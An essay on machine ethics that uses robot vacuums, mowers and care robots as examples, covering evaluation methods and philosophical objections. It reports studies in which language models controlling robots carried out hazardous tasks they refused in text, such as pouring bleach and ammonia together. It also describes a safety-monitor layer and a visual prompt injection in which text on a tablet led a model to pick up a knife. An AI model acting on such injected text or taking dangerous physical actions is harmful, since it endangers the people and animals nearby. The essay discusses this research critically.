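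Google DeepMind's newest edition, ASIMOV-Agentic, introduced in July 2026, comes closer to testing conduct. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether a model in charge of a robot refuses forbidden tasks, stops the robot when a person comes too close, blocks tasks the robot can't do, and asks for human help when something is unclear. *ARC* (2026) correctly objects that passing such a test doesn't certify a complete robot or settle what the robot may do at a particular site, though *ARC* also promotes its own scheme for filling that gap.

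### Models that refuse in text and comply on a robot

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, compared models' judgement in text with their conduct when controlling a robot. They gave seven recent models five tasks for a two-armed robot, including putting a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver into a toaster, and a lithium power bank into a pot of water. The models refused 73% of requests when a user asked for instructions in text, but 19% of the tasks in simulation when they saw camera images and controlled the grippers. Six of the models then controlled a real robot in the same way and refused 18% of 612 trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but went ahead with the task in every trial on the real robot.

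The models often failed to recognise the objects on the real robot, but that can't be the whole explanation for the low refusal rate. In simulation, the rate stayed at 18% when the team told the models what the objects were. The models never refused the power bank task when they controlled the simulated arms. When the team gave them the same list of objects in text and told them that they controlled a robot, they refused the task in 68 of 70 samples.

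The transcripts from the real robot show that the models failed to use what they had learned. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the bleach and the ammonia in 21 of 22 trials, but tried to pour them together in 18 of those 21. Models complied in 174 burner runs without once mentioning pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cite these hazards in text. This resembles the frame problem in that the relevant fact was available, but the model didn't use it when choosing an action. Only 12 of 214 safety refusals came after the task had started, so a cat that climbs into the drum halfway through would be especially at risk.

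Sun and colleagues used only five tasks, each with one wording. Some of the tasks are debatable, since putting a screwdriver into an unplugged toaster harms nobody. They also tested the models' own restraint, without an additional safety check.

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check. One model plans the robot's movements, and a second applies a written safety policy to the current camera images. The second model gives a safety score between 0 and 1 to the task, each proposed action, and critical moments such as opening the gripper. The program blocks anything that doesn't score above a threshold. The team tested the system on 92 simulated tasks, three times each, and on 13 tasks with a real arm. In one simulated task, a cat jumps into a laundry basket while the robot is putting a dumbbell into it.

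The check reduced harm for every model tested, where harm includes near misses such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the planner, the harm rate in simulation fell from 11.2% to zero, and the share of tasks completed safely rose from 79.0% to 80.8%. With the smaller GPT-6 Luna, the harm rate fell from 61.2% to 12.7%, which is still far too high for a home. Part of Luna's harm came from clumsy movement, which a better policy can't fix.

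On the real arm, four models caused no harm in 13 runs each, but a model with a true harm rate of up to about 21% could still produce that result. Each completed 11 of the 13 tasks, and all four failed to move a cleaver around a person's hand or hand someone a small knife. Some runs of those two tasks stopped partway, and in many the arm never began the movement. Excessive caution is better than an injury, but a care robot that cannot work near someone's hand would not be much use.

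### Comparison with a hand-written tree

| | Hand-written tree with simple sensors | Model supplies facts | Model applies rules | Model translates rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Listed questions about things the sensors can measure | Listed questions about almost anything visible | Also hazards nobody listed, if the model notices them | Written rules about facts the program can obtain |
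| Predictability | Same readings, same action | Same answer from the model, same action | The same model may refuse in text and comply on a robot | Same formula and facts, same verdict |
| Inspection | People can read all the rules | People can read the rules but not the recognition | People can read the policy but not how the model applies it | Specialists can read the formula |
| Speed | Practically instant | One model call per question | One or more model calls per action | Slow translation, then quick checks |
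| Cost | Almost nothing per decision | Computing for every question | Computing for every action | Mostly one translation per rule |

Some combinations of models are too slow to use. Zhu and colleagues first tried GPT-6 Luna as the reviewing model, and each check took about 20 seconds. In that time, a robot vacuum moving at 30 cm per second would travel six metres, so the check would finish too late to save a ladybird in its path. They switched to a faster model that returns only a score, and their checks then added about four seconds to a task that already took four minutes. However, Jindal and colleagues found that smaller, faster models generally scored lower on safety questions. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a small model marks each video frame green, yellow or red while a large model reasons about the scene more slowly.

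The safety checks are also cheap compared with the planning. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the checks account for half a US cent of the 79 cents each task costs. At 20 tasks a day, a household would still pay almost $5,800 a year, mostly for a model to control the arm. A robot vacuum that already has its own navigation would need only the checks, and a hand-written tree runs on a very cheap chip.

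The single safety score also hides the decision about how bad a miss is compared with a needless stop. When a model only supplies facts, the designer can make that decision openly by setting the threshold. A safety score combines the probability that a cat is in the drum with how bad the cat's death would be. If the robot starts the machine at a score of 0.8, nobody can tell from the score whether the model was fairly sure the drum was empty or gave the cat too little weight.

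Models that read text in camera images can also be misled by written instructions. In one of Zhu and colleagues' simulated tests, a tablet on the table displayed an instruction to put a knife in a person's hand. GPT-6.1 Sol should have picked up the ketchup but lifted the knife. Such attacks rarely worked on the stronger models, but a robot with an ultrasonic sensor and a decision tree isn't exposed to them because it can't read text.

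### Has the main obstacle gone?

Optimists can argue that recognition was always the main obstacle and that learned models have largely removed it. Bendel's rules were easy to write in 2017, but nobody could make a machine answer "Is it an animal?" for every creature it might find on a carpet. A general model can at least try to classify them all. It may also detect dangers that the designer forgot, and an owner can change its rules by typing a sentence.

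Sceptics can reply that the obstacle remains and is now harder to inspect. A missing branch can be found by reading a decision tree, but finding a model's blind spot usually requires testing the right case. Test results also apply only to the model that was tested. Under the same written policy, GPT-6 Astra caused no harm in simulation, while GPT-6 Luna caused harm in one run out of eight, so a supplier that replaces one with the other changes the robot's conduct even if its rules stay the same.

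For the ladybird robot, the optimists have the better case. Bendel's plan already relied on learned image recognition, so a more capable model adds little that people can't inspect, and the rule "stop for small animals" stays just as readable. Developers would still have to count how often the model misses an animal or stops the robot when there is none, on real floors.

The sceptics' case is stronger for a care robot, where designers would want the model to interpret words they couldn't define, such as "harm", "privacy" and "competent adult". The model will always produce an answer, often a sensible one. But if the robot wrongly enters the bathroom, the company can show the resident the rule the robot was meant to follow, yet can't explain why the model treated her silence as an emergency.

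## What the prototypes show, and whether it is ethics

The LADYBIRD prototype of 2017 was the first physical test of Bendel's claim. The students Alen Brisevac, Simone Calcagno and Barbara Stierli built it with ready-made modules and wrote the rules in Java. According to *Das LADYBIRD-Projekt*, the small robot interrupted its work for ladybirds "or similar objects".

This supports the narrow claim, because the robot went through all four steps, from sensor to action, without a new kind of AI.

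The project summary doesn't give the number of trials or the rates of misses and false alarms. "Similar objects" could mean that the students used stand-ins for live beetles, which would make the robot's response to a real one less certain, or that the robot stopped for anything small and red, such as a button. Trial numbers and error rates are also missing for the HAPPY HEDGEHOG mower.

Bendel wanted a demonstration, and the students delivered one. Before the project began, he wrote that his model was incomplete and meant to clarify a principle, and that the prototype should serve as an example for further work in science and industry. A problem arises only if someone cites the prototype as evidence that such a robot works in people's homes.

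### How researchers evaluated 48 ethical machines

Many machine ethics systems have been evaluated only lightly. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, searched eight databases and followed up related work until they found no more papers that met their criteria. They found 49 papers describing 48 machines, not including LADYBIRD. A system could qualify if a paper described it in enough detail for someone to build it, so some of the 48 may never have been built.

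Over half of the papers contained no evaluation or only an informal one, in which the researchers walked through a few example scenarios or said that the results looked reasonable. The others either tested the machine's output against some standard or proved formally that it met a specification. The survey also recorded what the machines could do:

| Feature | Share of machines |
|---|---|
| Takes real or simulated sensor data as input | 34% |
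| Processes its input automatically | 27% |
| Explains its output | nearly 35% |
| Lets the user give feedback | under 17% |

For about three machines out of four, then, a person had to prepare the input in some way before the machine could decide anything.

Later reviews give little reason to think this has changed. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, found that many publications still present no evaluation, which is especially noticeable where people write the rules in advance. They suspect that many proposals are never developed far enough to run. They give no percentage, so their survey can't show whether the share has risen or fallen. Reiter, Norman and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Moral Agents: Should Machines Take Ethical Responsibility?*, note that researchers generally test prototypes in controlled environments. All such figures are rough because,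 as *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) points out, the field has unclear boundaries and no review of it is likely to be exhaustive.

The lack of testing is particularly odd for rule-based machines. Explicit rules specify what the machine should do in each case, so a tester can easily check whether it followed them.

### What a hand-fed case tests

Suppose a tester types four answers into the LADYBIRD program: something is in the path, it is an animal, it fits into the suction opening, and it isn't a spider, woodlouse or fly. The program returns "stop". Four yes/no questions have only 16 combinations of answers, so a computer can check them all in a fraction of a second, and a correctly written decision tree will pass every check.

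This check is useful because it would reveal a missing branch or two questions in the wrong order. But the perfect score applies only to the decision logic, because the tester typed "animal: yes". Identifying the animal is the part of the job that is hardest for a robot under a sofa.

With a care robot, the person preparing the input also makes some of the moral judgements. The Andersons' method requires someone to score how autonomous a patient's refusal is. Before entering a high score, that person has to judge that the patient understands the consequences and that nobody is pressuring her. A good nurse might find that judgement harder than anything the program does afterwards.

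When a test supplies the machine with the facts it needs, failures are more informative than successes. Winfield's robot dithered between two endangered robots even though an external tracking system gave it accurate positions, so better sensors wouldn't have fixed the problem. A success shows only how well the machine could do if it always had the right facts.

Automatic input doesn't guarantee a test of the whole machine either, as that tracking system shows. A simulated sensor can make the test even easier, because the programmer decides how much noise and darkness to include.

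### How many clean runs are enough?

Even a test of the whole machine may be too short. Suppose a robot fails with probability *p* each time it meets a ladybird, and the encounters are independent. The probability that it gets through *n* encounters without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record can't rule out at 95% confidence, we set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

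Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

**p ≈ 3 / n**

If the true failure rate were higher than this, a clean record of that length would occur less than one time in 20. The true rate may of course be much lower, or even zero. The approximation is poor for very short tests, so the table uses the exact formula:

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
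|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A successful public demonstration belongs in the first row. Thirty runs without a failure would be respectable for a student project, but a robot that kills one ladybird in ten would still complete them about 4% of the time. A single failure in 30 runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 15%. To show that the rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 runs with no failures, or about 475 with one.

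The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the students had tested their robot ten times on each of three carpets, and its success depended entirely on the carpet. The 30 runs would then count as only three trials, and three successes are consistent with failure on up to 63% of carpets. Testers learn more from one run in each of 30 homes than from 30 runs in one laboratory.

Misses and false alarms need separate tests, and when the animal is rare, testing for misses takes far longer. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 10,000 small objects is a ladybird and that the robot meets 100 small objects per cleaning run, so it meets one ladybird every 100 runs. To show a miss rate below 1%, it has to meet 300 ladybirds without missing any, which takes 30,000 runs, or about 82 years of daily cleaning in one home. A thousand households could do it in a month, or testers could put ladybirds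 in the robot's way.

False alarms are easier to test because most objects on a floor aren't ladybirds. The robot can raise a false alarm for only about one ordinary object in 10,000 if about half of its stops are to be right. Showing that it meets this target takes about 30,000 objects without a false alarm, or 300 cleaning runs.

For a care robot, the test equivalent to placing ladybirds on the carpet would require arranging for 300 frail people to fall. Testers have to use actors or dummies, and then they need evidence that the robot responds to an actor as it would to a patient.

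### What counts as a right answer

To count failures, testers must know what a failure is. Tolmeijer and colleagues compare moral machines with thermostats. A good thermostat turns on the heating below a set temperature, and anyone with a thermometer can check it. A care robot is supposed to carry out its task in a morally acceptable way, and people disagree about what that is. It is a matter of fact whether a picture shows a giraffe, but it is controversial whether objective moral facts exist. Even philosophers who believe in such facts accept that they are harder to identify than an animal in a picture.

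Much of a test doesn't depend on settling this. When LADYBIRD runs over a beetle, testers can ask whether it recognised the beetle, whether it followed its rule, and whether the rule was right. They can answer the first question by looking at the carpet and the second by reading the program. Only the third is a moral question. Bendel recalls a participant at one event who portrayed ladybirds as little monsters that overrun the world, and the two of them would disagree only about the third question.

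For the third question, Tolmeijer and colleagues discuss three possible standards, each with a weakness:

- **Public opinion.** It varies between cultures, and a large majority can be wrong, as the former acceptance of slavery shows.
- **Ethicists.** They disagree about fundamental questions too, and some researchers doubt that they judge cases better than other people.
- **The law.** It is silent on most everyday matters. Lying is usually legal, but people would be outraged by a machine that deceived them all the time.

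The law is a good standard for how machines treat hedgehogs in Germany, because it forbids injuring them. It is much less useful when a patient wants to skip a tablet.

Tolmeijer and colleagues think these difficulties are less serious in practice than in theory. Dilemmas like the runaway trolley are rare, and ordinary people and experts largely agree on how to behave in many areas of life. If designers confine a machine to everyday situations, they can usually find an answer that nearly everyone accepts. In their survey, Tolmeijer and colleagues therefore recommend that experts in each field collect typical cases with agreed answers, and that researchers use them as benchmarks.

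Collecting everyday, uncontroversial cases is a good plan for a vacuum cleaner, but everyday cases can be controversial. Patients often refuse tablets, and experienced nurses can still disagree about whether to press them. Keeping only cases on which everyone agrees would exclude the ones in which a care robot most needs testing. According to Zhong and colleagues, the ETHICS dataset, a collection of short written scenarios for testing language models, deliberately contains only cases with a clear answer. A high score on such a collection shows that a machine avoids obvious mistakes.

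Testers could keep the disputed cases and score them differently. If nine out of ten nurses would call a doctor, a robot that does nothing has probably made a mistake. If only five would, neither choice should count as an error, but testers can still pass or fail the robot on whether it asked someone.

A team that writes both the rules and the tests for a machine is likely to overlook the same exceptions in both. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, considers independent validation necessary and found no generally accepted test cases for comparing researchers' machines. Zhong and colleagues observe that many researchers set their own criteria.

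### The objection that a safety rule isn't ethics

Suppose LADYBIRD passed all of these tests. Several philosophers would still say that it does nothing ethical.

Vincent C. Müller, in an essay for AI4Europe (2021), imagines a car with a rule that if there is a human on the road (H = 1) and the human isn't moving (M = 0), it brakes (B = 1). This sounds like an obligation, but a toaster follows the same rule with different labels when it switches on its coils if someone has pressed the button and the heat sensor isn't above its maximum. It makes no difference to the toaster whether the toast burns. Müller thinks the same is true of the car and the pedestrian, and that only the people who make the machine have obligations.

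Amanda Sharkey made a related argument in 2017. As Reiter and colleagues summarise it, a machine doesn't care about human lives and only decides as if it did, so the words "ethical" and "moral" can't meaningfully apply to its decisions. People are also involved in designing or training every machine, and they can't shift their responsibility onto it.

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins (2019) find machine ethicists' reasons for building moral machines weak. Those reasons are that such machines are inevitable, that they will prevent harm, and that robots will face situations too complex for ordinary programming. If the aim is to prevent harm, they argue, people want a safe machine. A lift door that reopens when it touches someone's arm prevents harm, but nobody calls it moral. They also doubt that people will ever agree on which ethical theory to program. They place the burden of proof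 on machine ethicists and argue that companies shouldn't develop moral machines for sale until someone meets it.

Etzioni and Etzioni (2017), in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, argue that society already has two ways of guiding machines such as driverless cars. Legislators and courts have made many moral choices collectively, such as whether a car must halt at a stop sign, and the car only has to comply. Other choices, such as whether to pick up a hitchhiker, are personal, and the machine should follow its owner's values. Both can guide the same action. For example, the law requires a car to yield to pedestrians, and the owner's values could determine how much extra room it gives them.

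Owners wouldn't have to state all these values themselves. Etzioni and Etzioni propose an "ethics bot", software that infers a person's moral preferences from records of their behaviour and passes them on to their machines. Their example of a very simple one is the Nest thermostat, which observes a household for a week before it adjusts the heating. In the rare crash where someone will be hurt whatever the car does, they would let the car choose at random and have no-fault insurance compensate the victim. They think building an ethics for machines around such cases is a mistake, which they call the "outlier fallacy".

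This proposal, applied to small animals, leads to almost the same machines as Bendel's. A machine would follow German law on hedgehogs and its owner's wishes on ladybirds. Etzioni and Etzioni see little need to teach machines ethics, while Bendel calls his vacuum cleaner a moral machine, but all three would have the vacuum cleaner do what its owner would do.

One weakness of Bendel's morality menu is that owners may never change its settings. Studies of pension contributions, organ donation and consumer technology show that most people keep the default, even when the choice is simple. If that also holds for the menu's sliders, the manufacturer's default will determine what happens to most spiders. An ethics bot avoids this problem, but it would have to learn how the owner treats spiders, which means more surveillance at home.

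The proposal depends on society having already regulated whatever it considers significantly harmful. This is roughly true of driving, which has detailed rules. It is less true of care at home, where no law specifies how many reminders amount to pressure. The owner is also the wrong party to ask when a care company owns the robot at a patient's bedside.

### Three replies

Bendel suggests using "machine morality" the way people use "artificial intelligence". A chess program doesn't think as a person does, yet the name "artificial intelligence" is useful because the program does something people need intelligence to do. Likewise, machine morality need not be identical to human morality. In a note to *Das LADYBIRD-Projekt*, he explains that by "decides" he means that a robot selects one of several given options, neither freely nor consciously. This answers Müller and Sharkey on the meaning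 of the word, because Bendel never claimed that the robot cares. But many people take "artificial intelligence" to mean a mind like their own, and they could misunderstand "machine morality" just as easily.

In *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen place machines on two scales, one for autonomy and one for sensitivity to moral considerations. A gun with a childproof lock is low on both. Its designers thought about children, but the gun can't respond to its situation. An aircraft's autopilot is fairly autonomous but has little moral sensitivity. LADYBIRD moves around by itself and responds to one kind of moral consideration, so it stands slightly above an ordinary robot vacuum. On this view, whether LADYBIRD does ethics is a matter of degree.

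However, a machine can rank lower on the scales and still give better protection. A mower's skid plate has no sensitivity to anything, but in tests on dead hedgehogs, skid plates were associated with far fewer wounds than cameras were. A designer who wants to spare hedgehogs should fit the skid plate first, even though it doesn't make the mower more moral on Wallach and Allen's account.

Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan replied to van Wynsberghe and Robbins in 2021. They accept that moral disagreement makes moral machines harder to build, but not that it makes them impossible, since people also disagree about human decisions and still have to make them. They also think that robots in rich social settings will need some moral skills, and they want to ask which moral machines are appropriate in which settings instead of arguing for or against all of them. Of the ten recent papers that Reiter and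 colleagues reviewed, theirs was the only one that openly favoured developing moral machines. The papers by Sharkey and by van Wynsberghe and Robbins were clearly opposed, and the other seven took no side.

### What remains without the word "moral"

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for whether a dispute is merely verbal. The two sides stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree.

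There is little left to dispute about LADYBIRD. Everyone can agree that the robot stops for ladybirds, that it doesn't care about them, that its designers chose the rule for the animals' sake, and that a better camera would help. Whether we call this ethics or safety doesn't change the robot's parts or its Java code. Müller's toaster example is a good argument against treating the robot as a being with duties, but it gives an engineer no reason to remove the ladybird rule.

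Rasmussen and colleagues want the European safety standard for robotic mowers to include a hedgehog test. If they succeed, a mower that spares hedgehogs will be called safe rather than moral, though the machine itself will be the same. People tend to call it "safety" when a machine avoids harms that society has already decided to prevent. Someone still has to argue for adding other harms to these, and machine ethics is a reasonable name for part of that work. Ordinary safety engineering might never have produced a rule for sparing ladybirds, because killing a ladybird does not injure a customer.

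There is still disagreement about what a care robot should do when a competent patient refuses her tablet. A designer who thinks only of preventing physical harm will have the robot remind her again and then report her, while one who also considers her right to decide may have it accept the refusal. The disagreement is more than verbal because it changes what the robot does. Requiring the robot to be safe doesn't settle it unless safety includes her independence as well as her health.

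Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's doubts about moral machines suggest a design in which the robot leaves such judgements to a person. That is often the better choice, especially while nobody has measured how reliably a robot can tell a free refusal from a confused one. But someone still has to program when the robot calls, whom it calls and what it does if nobody answers, and each of these settings balances the patient's privacy against her health. Designers can keep the moral decisions few and simple, but having the robot ask for help doesn't remove them all.

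The choice of words can also affect who gets blamed. Reiter and colleagues warn against using machines as moral scapegoats. They cite evidence that people who see a harm caused by AI as intentional often blame the AI as well as its developers and the company. A firm that advertises a "moral" robot could benefit from this after an accident. In the Cruise crash, people chose the fallback, set up the remote operation and decided what to tell regulators. Calling the car an agent, moral or otherwise, would not have changed who should answer for those decisions.

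Bendel says little about responsibility. He writes that in the household "the basic renouncing of responsibility seems not problematic". That may be acceptable when a robot harms a beetle indoors, but not when it harms a hedgehog on a lawn in Germany, where even negligence can lead to a fine. Etzioni and Etzioni say more clearly that owners, programmers and manufacturers must be liable for any harm that driverless cars do. They accept that a truly autonomous machine would have to bear some of the responsibility, but they see strong reasons to keep machines as partners of people, who remain the moral agents.
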